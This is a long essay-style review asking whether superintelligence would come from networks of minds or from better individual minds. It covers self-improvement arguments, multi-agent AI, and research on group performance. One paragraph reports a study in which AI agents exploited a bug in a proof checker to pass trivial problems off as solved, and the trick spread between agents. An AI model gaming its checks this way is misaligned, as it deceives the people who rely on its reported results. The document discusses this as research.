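Chollet compared self-improving AI to other things that feed on their own growth, such as investments and military empires. Yudkowsky replies that a nuclear bomb is a feedback loop too, and that loops differ enormously in speed. He guesses that if AI researchers could think a thousand times faster, they might make progress fifty times faster, since they would still have to wait for their computers. The exact number hardly matters, because Chollet's claim that brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI implies that thinking a thousand times faster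 would make almost no difference.

The two disagree less about the record of science than they seem to. Yudkowsky broadly accepts that recent scientific progress has been linear, which he blames on human bureaucracies and on every newborn having to learn everything from scratch. But he denies that progress in general is linear, citing the exponential growth of the world economy. Both could be right, because output can grow by a steady percentage while major discoveries arrive at a steady pace, and neither pattern is an explosion.

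They disagree about what keeps the loop slow. AI will face the same limits as people if the cause is the nature of discovery. If the cause is people themselves, AI might remove the limits, but a network made up mainly of people would still have them, however well connected.

### Earlier intelligence explosions

Evans and colleagues also start from the history of civilisation, but they think it contains several intelligence explosions. They argue that each created a new social unit of thought and did not depend on better individual brains. They begin with primates, whose intelligence rose with the size of their social groups rather than the difficulty of their habitats. Language then let each generation build on what the last one knew. Writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions plan over longer periods than any of their members could. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts didn't understand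 what they did for the economy as a whole, and Evans and colleagues conclude that the system was functionally more intelligent than the scribe.

The primate example doesn't fit Evans and colleagues' argument very well. They cite the social brain hypothesis, which holds that higher intelligence evolved mainly to cope with the demands of social life, but that explains how social life led to better individual minds. Language may have a similar problem, since chimpanzees can't master human language however many of them live together. Writing and bureaucracy are much better examples because they spread too quickly for evolution to have redesigned the brain. They greatly increased what societies could do, but over centuries or millennia, and Evans and colleagues don't show that each advance came faster than the one before. They use "explosion" to mean a large step up and make no claim about doubling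 times.

Evans and colleagues expect AI to continue the series. Language models learn from an enormous record of people communicating, so in this view the models contain social intelligence in a new form. They expect people to work increasingly in mixed teams, with one person directing many AI agents or one AI serving many people. An agent with a hard problem can make copies of itself, give each copy part of the work and combine the results. A copy that gets stuck can do the same, which produces temporary societies inside societies. They imagine eight billion people interacting with hundreds of billions of AI agents, and eventually trillions, and mention Moltbook, a social network for such agents, as an early glimpse.

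Such a society would need institutions. A courtroom works because everyone knows what a judge, a lawyer and a jury are supposed to do, whoever fills those roles. Evans and colleagues want similar roles for AI agents. They also want AI systems to check one another. For example, a labour department's AI could examine a company's hiring software for discrimination. They warn that governments worried about one gigantic mind may make policies against a technology that never exists.

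### A society inside one model

Evans and colleagues also look for societies of minds inside single AI models. Their evidence is a study that two of them co-wrote, *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026). Reasoning models write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. Developers train them by rewarding correct answers, and the study examined what the models learn to do in those steps.

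They gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other subjects to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to ordinary chat models, including one built on the same base as each reasoning model. Another AI model then counted how often each model's text contained questions that it went on to answer, shifts in perspective, conflict between perspectives, or reconciliation of those perspectives. On the same problems, and after allowing for text length, DeepSeek-R1's text was about 35 percentage points more likely than its ordinary counterpart's to contain questions and answers, and 21 points more likely to contain shifts in perspective. For QwQ-32B the differences were 46 and 38 points. On one chemistry problem, DeepSeek-R1's text repeatedly included objections to its own ideas, while the ordinary model's went straight to a wrong answer.

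The AI judge also divided each text among different "voices" and gave each one a personality. In the chemistry problem it found five, including a sceptical checker. Kim and colleagues tested this method on 1,196 human debates without speaker labels. The judge's estimates of the number of speakers had a correlation of 0.86 with the true figures, and it matched words to speakers with 82% accuracy when there were two speakers and 69% when there were four. But a judge that can tell real people apart this well would also find several speakers in dialogue written by one novelist, so the test can't establish that a model contains several minds.

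To test whether the conversational style improves reasoning, Kim and colleagues changed it directly in a much smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into thousands of features that researchers can strengthen or weaken. They chose a feature that activates on expressions of surprise such as "Oh!", mostly in conversations. The model then played Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4, for example, the player can make 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

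In another experiment, they trained two very small models on either dialogues or monologues that solved the same problems correctly. Both groups then practised Countdown, with rewards only for correct answers and the right format. The table gives the main accuracy results.

| Change | Model | With the change | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger surprise feature | DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B | 54.8% | 27.1% (unchanged model) |
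| Dialogues before practice, at step 40 | Qwen-2.5-3B | about 38% | about 28% (monologues) |
| Dialogues before practice, at step 150 | Llama-3.2-3B | about 40% | about 18% (monologues) |

A version of the Qwen model that had not been trained on the dialogues or the monologues went from almost no correct answers to about 58% through practice alone. As it improved, it questioned itself and argued with itself more often, although nobody rewarded it for doing so. This suggests that internal debate is useful enough for a model to develop it on its own. However, the voices rarely reconciled their views, so they seem to have competed more than they cooperated.

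A simpler possible explanation for the effect of surprise is that "Oh!" prompts another attempt, whether or not there is a second voice. Strengthening the surprise feature also made the model check its results almost six more times per problem, and checking is extremely useful in a game where most attempts fail. Kim and colleagues estimate that most of the gain did not come through checking and similar strategies, but their estimate depends on how well an AI judge can identify those strategies. Weakening the feature reduced accuracy only from 27.1% to 23.8%, so the model didn't rely on it much.

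Evans and colleagues overstate the evidence when they write that conversational structure "causally accounts for" the advantage of reasoning models on hard tasks. The direct experiments used small models, mostly on an arithmetic game, and the evidence about large models is statistical. Kim and colleagues are more careful, acknowledging that the models were small and the tasks simple. They also don't take sides on whether the models' reasoning text is a discussion among simulated people or one mind imagining such a discussion.

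Even a perfect version of the experiment would give only limited support to the plural view, because a single model wrote all the voices. The results suggest that good reasoning resembles an argument between people with different opinions, but also that one mind can have that argument alone. Someone who expects a single superintelligence could cite the same results just as well.

### Patchwork AGI

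In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind argue that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork" of separate AI agents, none of which is generally intelligent by itself. In their example, one agent takes charge of producing a financial report and asks a second to find news and company filings. A third extracts the figures, a fourth writes and runs code to analyse them, and the first summarises the results. No agent could have produced the report alone. If enough agents with different skills could find and hire one another, the network might be able to do anything that people routinely do.

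Tomašev and colleagues expect cost to create demand for many specialised agents, and for software that sends each task to the right one, because the most powerful model is too expensive for most jobs and businesses often choose a cheaper one that is good enough. Agents also have advantages over human employees when they work together, because they can exchange information much faster and may be copies of the same model. People might still do some jobs in the network, especially physical ones. Tomašev and colleagues would call such a network a patchwork AGI in a weaker sense, as long as the agents set the goals and coordinated the work.

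A lack of common communication standards could delay this, because each connection between agents would then require special work. So could the need for companies to reorganise before they can make good use of agents. With electricity and computers, the cost of reorganising lowered measured productivity for a while before the gains arrived. If putting agents to work remains expensive, the network will have few connections and general ability will emerge later, but if it becomes cheap, the network could grow very quickly, perhaps before anyone has made it safe. A better program for distributing tasks could also produce a sudden jump in ability without any improvement in the agents.

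A patchwork AGI might be hard to recognise, since there would be no single system to test. Tomašev and colleagues suggest checking whether networks routinely solve problems that none of their members can solve, across a wide range of subjects. This test adds breadth to the strong form of collective intelligence. They also suggest watching for stable groups of agents that exchange unusually large amounts of information.

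Progress in individual models has weakened part of the argument. Tomašev and colleagues pointed to gaps in what any one model could do, and noted that most models could not complete software tasks longer than about three hours. Models can now complete much longer tasks, and the fewer gaps a model has, the less it needs other models to fill them. The argument from cost still holds, because a company may prefer cheap specialists even when an expensive generalist could do everything. But in that case the network saves money without supplying a general ability that no single model has.

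### Could the many act as one?

A society of many minds could still have one dominant member, or act as a single mind. Evans and colleagues point out that a corporation or state already has a single legal identity and acts in ways that no member fully controls. Tomašev and colleagues expect that AI agents could form groups with aims of their own, as some philosophers believe human organisations do.

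AI could make such groups much more unified than any company. Human organisations need layers of managers because one person can talk to only a few others at a time. Genewein and colleagues observe that an AI chief executive could, almost literally, talk to every employee, and that all the employees could be copies of the same AI. The millions of members of such a collective might disagree with each other less than the members of a small committee do.

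Yudkowsky thinks it matters little whether a system is "a hundred agents or a single agency" if it pursues goals coherently from the outside. That seems right for anyone who has to compete with the system. But the difference could matter to someone trying to control it, because members with different aims might report on one another or refuse to cooperate.

Evans and colleagues' answer is to set power against power, as the founders of the United States tried to do. This is sensible advice for building a plural society, but it gives no reason to expect that one will appear if the advice isn't followed. Their own examples of earlier intelligence explosions are not very reassuring, because writing and bureaucracy allowed millions of people to work together but also allowed one court to rule an empire.

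## The case that superintelligence needs better individual minds

People who hold the better-minds view accept that groups can do far more than individuals. But they think that members' understanding limits what a group can achieve, and that better organisation raises this limit only so far, because it puts more brains to work on a problem without improving any of them. Bostrom, who has done much to develop the case, points out that every invention and scientific theory has had to pass through a human brain, and argues that brain power is probably the main limit on how fast civilisation develops.

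### Good's argument

The classic argument comes from the statistician I. J. Good. Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which later writers usually date to 1965, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. The argument has four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine would be far better than any person at every intellectual activity.
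2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than any person could.
4. Those machines could design still better ones, and so on, which would produce an intelligence explosion.

The first step is a definition, and few people would dispute the second. The fourth doesn't follow directly from the third, because a machine might be a better designer than any human and still be unable to improve on itself. Chalmers (2010) fills this gap in *The Singularity*. If people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, it can't be better than the best machine people could design. But it is a better designer than they are, so it can design a machine better than their best, and therefore better than itself.

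Good compared the machine with one person, but companies design machines, using textbooks and earlier designs. A machine that outperformed every individual engineer might still be a worse designer than the company that built it, an objection close to Chollet's. To avoid this problem, Good's argument has to start with a machine that outperforms whole design teams, or with enough copies of the machine to form a team.

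A reader of *SRG 4*, a reading-group guide to part of Bostrom's 2014 book, tested the argument on people by replacing "machine" with "person" throughout, so that an ultraintelligent person produces even better people. The logic is the same, but the conclusion seems much less likely because nobody knows how to make people much cleverer. Another reader replied that a wasp could be far more intelligent than other wasps and still be unable to build a simple computer, so being much better than the rest of one's kind is not enough if the task is too hard.

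### Chalmers's version

Chalmers set out the argument more carefully. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average person and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person. "AI++", or superintelligence, must exceed the most intelligent human by at least as much as that human exceeds a mouse. His premises are that there will be AI within centuries, AI+ within decades of AI, and AI++ within decades of AI+. Each premise assumes that nothing, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest, prevents people or machines from using their abilities.

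For the first premise, Chalmers argues that the brain is a kind of machine, which engineers could eventually copy in software. He also argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people who can plan ought to produce it faster.

The second premise depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, a way of creating intelligence that people can easily improve to create greater intelligence. Programming and machine learning are probably extendible, since almost any program can be improved. Having children, the usual way of creating human intelligence, isn't extendible because parents can't make their children smarter by getting better at conceiving them, though genetic engineering might change that. Chalmers also considers drugs, implants and better surroundings for the brain, but expects any approach that keeps a biological core to be at most the first stage of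 an intelligence explosion, because biological processing is slow and the brain's design may impose other limits.

The third premise depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, intelligence grows a hundredfold in 49 generations. But if returns diminish, so that a gain of 10% leads to one of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, intelligence never rises by more than about 21% in total. Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind.

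Chalmers's argument works for any ability that makes it easier to create systems with more of that ability and that brings other important abilities with it, so intelligence doesn't have to be a single thing. For machines, the ability could be programming, while for a network of people it would have to be something like skill at inventing better ways to work together. People have this skill, but it isn't obvious that a committee with an excellent procedure is much better than other committees at inventing a better one.

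### Why more people might not be enough

No number of chimpanzees, however well organised, could do physics. They could divide up the work only if some parts of it were simple enough for a chimpanzee, and nobody has found a way to break physics into such parts. People who hold the better-minds view suspect that some ideas are as far beyond humans as physics is beyond chimpanzees, in which case adding more humans would not help with those ideas.

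This is a strong argument against relying on numbers, but it proves less than it seems to, because brains do physics even though neurons are much simpler than chimpanzees. Also, unlike a chimpanzee, a person with enough time and paper can follow the instructions of any computer program, including one cleverer than the person, and this advantage may matter more than the size of the gap. In practice this would be hopelessly slow, and somebody would first have to write the program. The view that superintelligence needs better individual minds is therefore easier to defend as a claim about what groups can do in a reasonable time, with organisation that people know how to design.

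Some discoveries also need one person to hold all the relevant facts in mind. If one specialist knows a puzzling result and another knows the theorem that explains it, neither may realise that the other can help. Groups do help in other ways. AI Impacts notes that teaching someone a task often takes less effort than leaving them to work it out, so a discovery needs to happen only once before everyone can use it. Genewein and colleagues add that Einstein could not have produced general relativity if he had needed to farm or hunt for his food. Society gave him the time and the mathematics, but it is hard to see how a group could have come up with the theory in his place.

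In his 2014 book, Bostrom imagines a "MegaEarth" with about a million times the present population. If one scientific genius of Einstein's calibre is born for every 10 billion people, 700,000 of them would be alive there at once. Even then, much of the gain would come from having more exceptional individuals, and they might duplicate one another's discoveries.

Closer connections between brains would not obviously solve the problem either. *SRG 4* summarises Bostrom's reasons for doubting that brain implants will lead to superintelligence. Implants carry serious health risks, and eyes and ears already bring in information very well. The brain would probably still be slow to use information that arrived faster. Sending a thought straight from one brain to another seems infeasible because each brain stores concepts in its own way. These problems count against Heylighen's hope that direct links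 to the brain would complete the global brain.

### What digital minds can do

Digital minds would have advantages that people can't get by working together. Genewein and colleagues list six, and the last column of the table below gives the nearest equivalent for connected people.

| Advantage | What a digital mind could do | What connected people do |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output speed | Take in several books in seconds | Read and talk at an ordinary pace |
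| Processing speed | Think faster on a better computer | Work in parallel |
| Memory | Keep far more material in mind at once | Use notes and databases |
| Independence from hardware | Move to another computer | Keep the brains they have |
| Lossless copying | Start copies that know everything the original knew | Spend years educating each new person |
| Sharing experience | Pass on directly what one copy has learned | Teach and write |

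Notes and databases only partly replace a larger memory, because someone has to know what to look up. Copying makes the greatest difference to the number of experts. A research field needs decades to train ten thousand more, while the owner of a digital expert could make ten thousand copies as soon as enough computers were free. All six advantages also grow as computers improve, and although people benefit from faster computers too, they still have to read the results.

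Genewein and colleagues mention some possible disadvantages of digital minds. Digital computers may use more energy than brains for the same work. They also cite Neil Lawrence, who argues that people form deep, simple ideas about the world because they communicate so slowly, and that machines without this limit may never need to form such ideas. If so, a mind that could take in everything might understand it less well.

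They also discuss an "abstraction barrier", the hypothesis that AI trained on human writing can recombine human concepts but can't find fundamentally new ones. They think it highly unlikely that a model trained only on pre-Newtonian science could have worked out general relativity. AI systems have recently proved major theorems, but this doesn't settle the matter, because a new proof doesn't always need a new concept. If the barrier is real, digital minds may be faster and more numerous than human ones without being better in the sense that the chimpanzee argument requires.

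### Bostrom on networks

Bostrom takes networks of people seriously as a route to superintelligence. According to *SRG 4*, his book holds that a large connected system could become superintelligent and that the internet is a contender. It lists ways to make such systems more capable, including better communication, incentives that reward useful work, fewer bureaucratic failures and better methods of combining what people know. These improvements are already under way but gradual.

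In a 2009 essay, Bostrom says that efforts to improve collective intelligence hold "great promise" and that people should pursue them vigorously. But he expects biological brains to lose their leading role in the longer run, because machines can be faster, better designed and easy to copy. *SRG 4* likewise reports that most of the routes in the book probably end in machine superintelligence. Organising humanity better might only make that happen sooner.

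Bostrom's remarks about the internet waking up also give little support to the idea that connecting more people would be enough, because computing power is central to what he describes. In a passage that organism.earth quotes, he imagines an online system that has computing power and everything else it needs for explosive growth except "one crucial ingredient". When someone adds the ingredient, the system might "blaze up with superintelligence".

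Readers of the guide disagreed about how capable organisations could become. One thought they probably couldn't become much more capable than they are now. Another replied that there is no upper limit to what a team of people could do with better and better AI. A third objected that most of the superintelligence would then come from the AI. The second reader accepted this but thought people would still have to supply the initiative. Such a team could be superintelligent, but its success would be evidence for better minds at least as much as for better organisation.

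### When improvements feed on themselves

Suppose the first improvement to a system takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before. As with hyperbolic growth, the total time stays finite, approaching 24 months but never exceeding it. If each improvement instead takes 1.2 times as long as the last, there is no explosion.

| Time compared with the previous improvement | First 5 | First 10 | First 20 |
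|---|---|---|---|
| Half as long | 23 months | just under 24 months | just under 24 months |
| The same | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| 1.2 times as long | 7.4 years | 26 years | 187 years |

If each time is *r* times the one before, and *r* is below 1, the total time is the first time divided by (1 − *r*). Here that is 12 ÷ 0.5, or 24 months. If *r* were 0.9, it would be ten years.

The ratio depends on how much harder each improvement is than the last and how much each one speeds up the system's work. If every improvement doubles the speed of research and takes the same amount of work as the last, each takes half as long as the one before. If each takes 2.4 times as much work as the last, the ratio is 2.4 ÷ 2, or 1.2, and progress slows down even though the researchers keep getting faster.

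The best reason to expect more from digital minds than from connected people is that digital minds could speed up their own thinking. In a 1996 essay that Chalmers quotes, Yudkowsky imagined AI researchers who take two years of their own time to double the speed of computers. Because they run on those computers, their next two years of thinking take only one year by the clock, and the two after that take six months. Yudkowsky later marked the essay obsolete, but it shows how the feedback would work. The people who improve the internet don't run on it, so better tools can save them time on searching and travelling but don't make them think faster.

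Shrinking times aren't enough, because the gains could shrink too. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the AI researcher Toby Walsh points out that if each improvement is half the size of the previous one, a system can improve forever without doubling its intelligence. Even in his published reply to Walsh, *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), Roman Yampolskiy expects improvements to become rarer and smaller once researchers have made the easy ones.

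*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) states both conditions as a theorem. Ability becomes infinite at a finite date only if the times between improvements add up to a finite total and the gains add up to infinity. The gains can be small. In one example, ability still becomes infinite when the *n*th improvement adds only 1/*n* and the times between improvements shrink slightly faster than 1/*n*. But even huge gains can't produce a singularity if every improvement takes at least a month.

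An explosion in the ordinary sense doesn't require infinite ability. If the time between improvements fell from 12 months to one month and then stopped falling, there would still be twelve improvements a year. So how far ability gets before the process reaches a limit matters more than whether it has one.

### Thorstad's objections

*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) argues that growth in machine intelligence would slow long before machines became vastly more intelligent than people. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked. The first fish are easy to catch, but the ones that remain are deeper and warier. Better researchers may catch them sooner, but they can't add more fish, so Thorstad expects AI researchers to face the same problem as human ones.

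Genewein and colleagues accept that research gets harder but argue that digital researchers are easy to multiply. Sustaining progress in computer chips now takes about eighteen times as many researchers as in the 1970s. An AI company might run eighteen times as many digital researchers within hours by taking computers off other work, or within weeks by installing new ones. This is a good reply to a one-off increase in difficulty. But if difficulty keeps rising, the number of researchers must too, and eighteen copies can't finish a job eighteen times sooner if it is hard to divide. Genewein and colleagues also estimate that the computing power available for AI, adjusted for better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. Part of that growth comes from spending, which rises 2.5-fold a year. Ten more years at that rate would multiply spending by almost ten thousand.

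Bottlenecks are another problem. If a process spends a tenth of its time on something that nobody can speed up, it can never run more than ten times faster, however much the rest improves. Thorstad thinks that mining materials, building factories and generating power will hold AI back in this way. Genewein and colleagues agree that experiments and chip manufacturing will slow things down. The disagreement is mostly about how large the slow part is. When Yudkowsky guessed that thinking a thousand times faster might make AI research fifty times faster, he was in effect assuming that researchers spend about 2% of their time waiting for things that faster thinking can't speed up.

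Thorstad also argues that large increases in computing power have brought only modest gains in ability. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding, exponential growth in computing power produced roughly linear gains.

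That result depends partly on the scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so a player with a 400-point lead should score about ten times as much as their opponent, and one with an 800-point lead about a hundred times as much. Steady gains in rating are therefore exponential gains in that ratio. Chalmers had already warned that an intelligence explosion will almost always disappear under some measure of intelligence, and that the argument needs a measure that fits what people ordinarily mean by the word. Nobody has agreed on one, which is a problem for both sides.

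Thorstad's most convincing objection is to the evidence for the proportionality thesis. Chalmers supports the thesis by arguing that a fairly small difference in ability separated Alan Turing, who could design a computer, from an average person, who could design nothing important. Thorstad replies that one example from the earliest days of computing can't show that returns will stay high through many generations of machines. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was but worse at designing computers, so the example may not be about intelligence at all.

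Bostrom's version has a similar weakness. In his 2014 book, he treats the rate of improvement as the effort and skill applied to a system divided by the system's resistance to improvement. He expects resistance to stay low, for example because an AI trained on a small collection of texts could learn from a whole library. Thorstad accepts that this would help but points out that once the AI has read the library, it needs another source of improvement.

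These objections make a long explosion doubtful, but they don't show that better minds are unnecessary. Thorstad allows that research may take AI some way beyond present knowledge, and a digital mind could be much more capable than any group of people even if it improved slowly. Chalmers notes that a limited gain in intelligence combined with a large gain in speed would have some of the same effects as an explosion. Thorstad's objections also apply to networks of people, who face the same shrinking supply of easy ideas and the same bottlenecks, and who can't copy themselves.

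### Many copies of one mind

A digital mind that copies itself a million times is also a group. Genewein and colleagues consider what would happen if individual AI systems stopped improving at about the level of an ordinary person while computing power kept growing. Companies could then run millions of them at high speed, and the systems could divide up problems as human organisations do. The group might be superintelligent even though none of its members was a genius. Chalmers doesn't count extra speed as extra intelligence, so he would describe the group differently, but it could still get more done than any human organisation.

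This brings the better-minds view much closer to the plural view, and means the copies may have the usual problems of groups. A million copies of one mind might also all overlook the same mistake. Genewein and colleagues say human groups gain from having members with different skills as well as from having more members, and that it is an open question how much a group of identical systems can gain.

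In one study, AI agents tried to prove difficult conjectures at a simulated mathematics conference. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. Fast communication spread this trick as efficiently as it would have spread a good idea, and other agents used it on problems they hadn't solved. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. The researchers thought the objectors could have contained the cheating if they had been able to punish it or call in the experimenters. Evans and colleagues recommend institutions of this kind.

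The possibility of a superintelligence made of ordinary minds also weakens the chimpanzee argument. If millions of digital minds at roughly human level could be enough, no member has to think better than a human. The members may only need to think faster, share what they learn and copy themselves. Humanity already has more than eight billion minds, so it doesn't lack numbers. The case against a human superintelligence then depends on how slowly people think and communicate, and on how far better organisation could make up for that.

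## Do groups outperform their best members?

Better organisation could produce a superintelligence only if it let groups do things that their cleverest members can't. Researchers have compared groups with individuals for more than eighty years, with conflicting results. In *Collective intelligence in teams*, Janssens, Meslec and Leenders (2022) distinguish weak synergy, where a group outperforms its average member, from strong synergy, where it outperforms its best member. Weak synergy is much easier to achieve, but it isn't a reason to prefer the group to its best member.

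Whether a group outperforms its best member depends largely on how the task allows people to combine their efforts. They may be able to average their answers, adopt an answer that one of them has found, or divide up the work.

### Averaging and voting

At a livestock fair in 1906, about 800 people guessed the weight of an ox. Their guesses varied widely, but when the statistician Francis Galton averaged them, the result was very accurate. Some guessed too high and others too low, so most of the errors cancelled out.

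How well errors cancel depends on whether people make the same ones. Suppose that *n* people make estimates that are right on average, that each person's error has variance *s*², and that the errors of any two people have a correlation of *r*. The sum of all the errors then has variance *ns*² + *n*(*n* − 1)*rs*², where the first part comes from each person's own error and the second from what the errors have in common. Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the mean:

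*s*²(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*)

As the group grows, (1 − *r*)/*n* shrinks towards zero but *r* stays the same, so the typical error (the square root of the variance) never falls below *s*√*r*. The table shows the group's typical error when one person is typically off by 10.

| People | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.2 | *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 5.3 | 7.4 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 4.6 | 7.1 |
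| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 4.5 | 7.1 |

If people's errors have a correlation of 0.2, adding nine people cuts the error almost in half, and adding the next 999,990 reduces it by less than one more point. Some correlation is hard to avoid, because people go to similar schools, read the same news and are misled by the same illusions. If everybody tends to guess too high, averaging their guesses doesn't correct that bias.

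An average can also be worse than the best estimate in it. Suppose a group of ten includes one expert who is typically off by 2, while the others are typically off by 10, and all the errors are independent. The average is typically off by 3. The group would need 25 members to beat its expert, and if the other members' errors had a correlation of 0.2, no number of members would be enough. Giving the expert's estimate more weight would help, but the group has to know who the expert is, and confidence is a poor guide. According to research reviewed in *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* (Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues, 2025), confident people have more influence on group decisions, and working together increases errors most in overconfident pairs.

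In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published a similar theory about majority votes between a right answer and a wrong one. His jury theorem assumes that every voter has the same chance of being right and that they vote independently. If that chance is above one-half, a larger group is more likely to reach the right answer, and the probability approaches certainty as the group grows. When each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority vote is right 65% of the time with three voters, 75% with 11, and 98% with 101. If each voter's chance is below one-half, larger groups do worse, and the majority in a very large group is almost certainly wrong.

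The theorem relies heavily on voters being independent. Suppose that voters are still right 60% of the time overall, but one question in ten is misleading. Each voter has a 15% chance of getting a misleading question right and a 65% chance of getting any other question right. A huge electorate would get almost all the ordinary questions right and almost all the misleading ones wrong, so its accuracy would approach 90% but never exceed it. *Three heads are better than two* lists the journalist James Surowiecki's conditions for a wise crowd, which likewise include private information and opinions that don't depend on what other people think.

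Voting doesn't guarantee strong synergy either. If three people are independently right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time, their majority is right only 79% of the time, so they should let the first person decide. And voters can only choose among answers that somebody has already thought of.

### When one solver is enough

When an answer is hard to find but easy to check, a group needs only one member to find it, because the others will recognise it. *The more the merrier?* calls this process "truth-wins". If each of *n* people independently has a chance *p* of solving the problem, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. When *p* is 10%, three people have a 27% chance and fifty people have a 99.5% chance. Large groups are therefore very good at finding answers that a few people can reach. But if *p* is zero for everyone, adding people makes no difference, which is the point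 of the chimpanzee argument.

On any one problem, such a group only matches its best member. Over a series of problems it can do better than any single member, since different people may solve different ones. Two people who each solve 60% of a set of puzzles will solve 84% between them if their successes are independent.

People can also combine partial insights. Janssens and colleagues describe an experiment in which students had to work out which number each letter stood for. Groups of three did better than the best of three people working alone, but pairs did not beat the best of two. This is a demanding comparison because the best of three people is usually well above average. In *Collective Cognition in Humans*, Clément, Krause and colleagues (2013) found strong synergy in a more everyday task, reconstructing a sentence from a public announcement. This would make sense if different listeners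 had caught different words.

Many encouraging results show only weak synergy. Blanchard and colleagues gave five tests to 105 pairs of Australian students, and on every test the pairs did better than the average of their two members. One test used questions that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. For example, if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, how much does the ball cost? (It costs five cents.) Individuals got 48% right and pairs got 70%. On questions about Australian geography, which require less working out, the gain was smaller, from 71% to 75%. On both tests the students had already answered each question alone, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking about it twice.

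Talking can also hinder a group. In a Yale experiment that Janssens and colleagues describe, brainstorming groups produced significantly fewer ideas than the same number of people working separately. One likely reason is that only one person can speak at a time, and the others may forget their ideas while they wait.

### Dividing the work

The aircraft company succeeds mainly by dividing its work, but people who divide work also have to fit the pieces together. Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues (2021) studied this trade-off in *Task complexity moderates group synergy*, using one kind of problem. Participants assigned students to rooms, trying to give them rooms they liked while obeying rules such as keeping two particular students apart. The researchers could make the problem more complex by adding students, rooms and rules.

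On the most complex versions, groups were as fast as their fastest members, according to *Can we predict whether a team of interacting individuals will outperform*, a summary from CSSLab, the laboratory behind the study. They were also more efficient than the most efficient individuals, though not on simple versions. The groups' solutions got worse as the problems became more complex, and groups were more efficient only because their speed more than made up for this. That is an advantage if time matters, but a group that works faster doesn't necessarily understand the problem better.

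Most studies use only one or a few tasks, so it is hard to tell whether their results conflict or describe different kinds of work. In *The Task Space*, Hu, Whiting and colleagues (2026) tested 1,231 people on 20 very different tasks, each at three levels of complexity. People worked alone or in groups of three or six. Depending on the task and its complexity, groups ranged from three times worse than the best individual to 60% better.

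The researchers also described each task by 24 features, such as whether it involves planning or has a correct answer. These features predicted group performance on new tasks significantly better than older task categories did. Knowledge at Wharton's *When do teams outperform individuals* reports that groups excelled at making words from a set of letters, where everyone can see that an answer is right. They struggled to write and choose an advertising slogan because they had no way to settle disagreements about which was best. Whether an answer can be checked seems to matter more than whether the task is creative.

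Groups do best once someone has turned a vague question into one with a recognisable answer, which is a serious limitation for a would-be superintelligence. A mathematician can usually check a proof more easily than find one, but nobody can quickly check which research programme will pay off in twenty years, or which constitution a country should adopt. Teams of AI agents also have trouble using their best members. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) found that such teams matched or beat their average member but not their best one.

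### Do groups have a general intelligence?

A superintelligence has to do well in virtually all domains, so it matters whether groups have a general ability that carries over from one task to another. Individuals seem to have one, since people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists summarise this tendency as a single statistical factor, the g factor.

Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, looked for a group equivalent of individual general intelligence, which they called the c factor. In their first study, 40 groups of three people spent up to five hours on tasks that included solving visual puzzles, brainstorming, making moral judgements and negotiating over limited resources. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, with an average correlation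 of 0.28. One factor accounted for about 43% of the variance in scores, and the next for 18%. In a second study, with 152 groups of two to five people, the figures were 44% and 20%.

A first factor can account for about 43% of the variance even when the tasks are only modestly correlated. If every pair of *k* tasks has the same correlation *ρ*, the first factor accounts for (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)/*k* of the variance. With five tasks and a correlation of 0.28, that is 42%. Five uncorrelated tasks would give 20%. Still, intelligence tests for individuals typically give between 30% and 50%, so by this measure groups look much like individuals.

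The c factor also predicted how well groups in the first study played checkers against a computer, with a correlation of 0.52. In the second study it predicted, less strongly, how well they designed a building under strict rules. Across both studies, c correlated only weakly with the average intelligence of a group's members (0.15) and with that of their most intelligent member (0.19). It was higher in groups whose members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes, and in groups whose members took turns speaking more equally. Groups with more women also did better, largely because women scored higher on the emotion test.

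If these results hold, they favor the global-brain view. Woolley and colleagues point out that it should be much easier to raise a group's intelligence than a person's, perhaps with better electronic tools for working together.

### The dispute over the c factor

Crede and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, reanalysed six sets of data and found that the general factor explained little of the variation in many of the tasks. They also thought that low effort might explain what correlation there was, because a group that doesn't try will do badly at everything, which makes unrelated tasks look related. Another possible source of error is that the same people do every task, so their individual abilities affect all the scores. Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018), in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*, replied that their critics had misinterpreted some of the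 evidence and that the data did not support either explanation.

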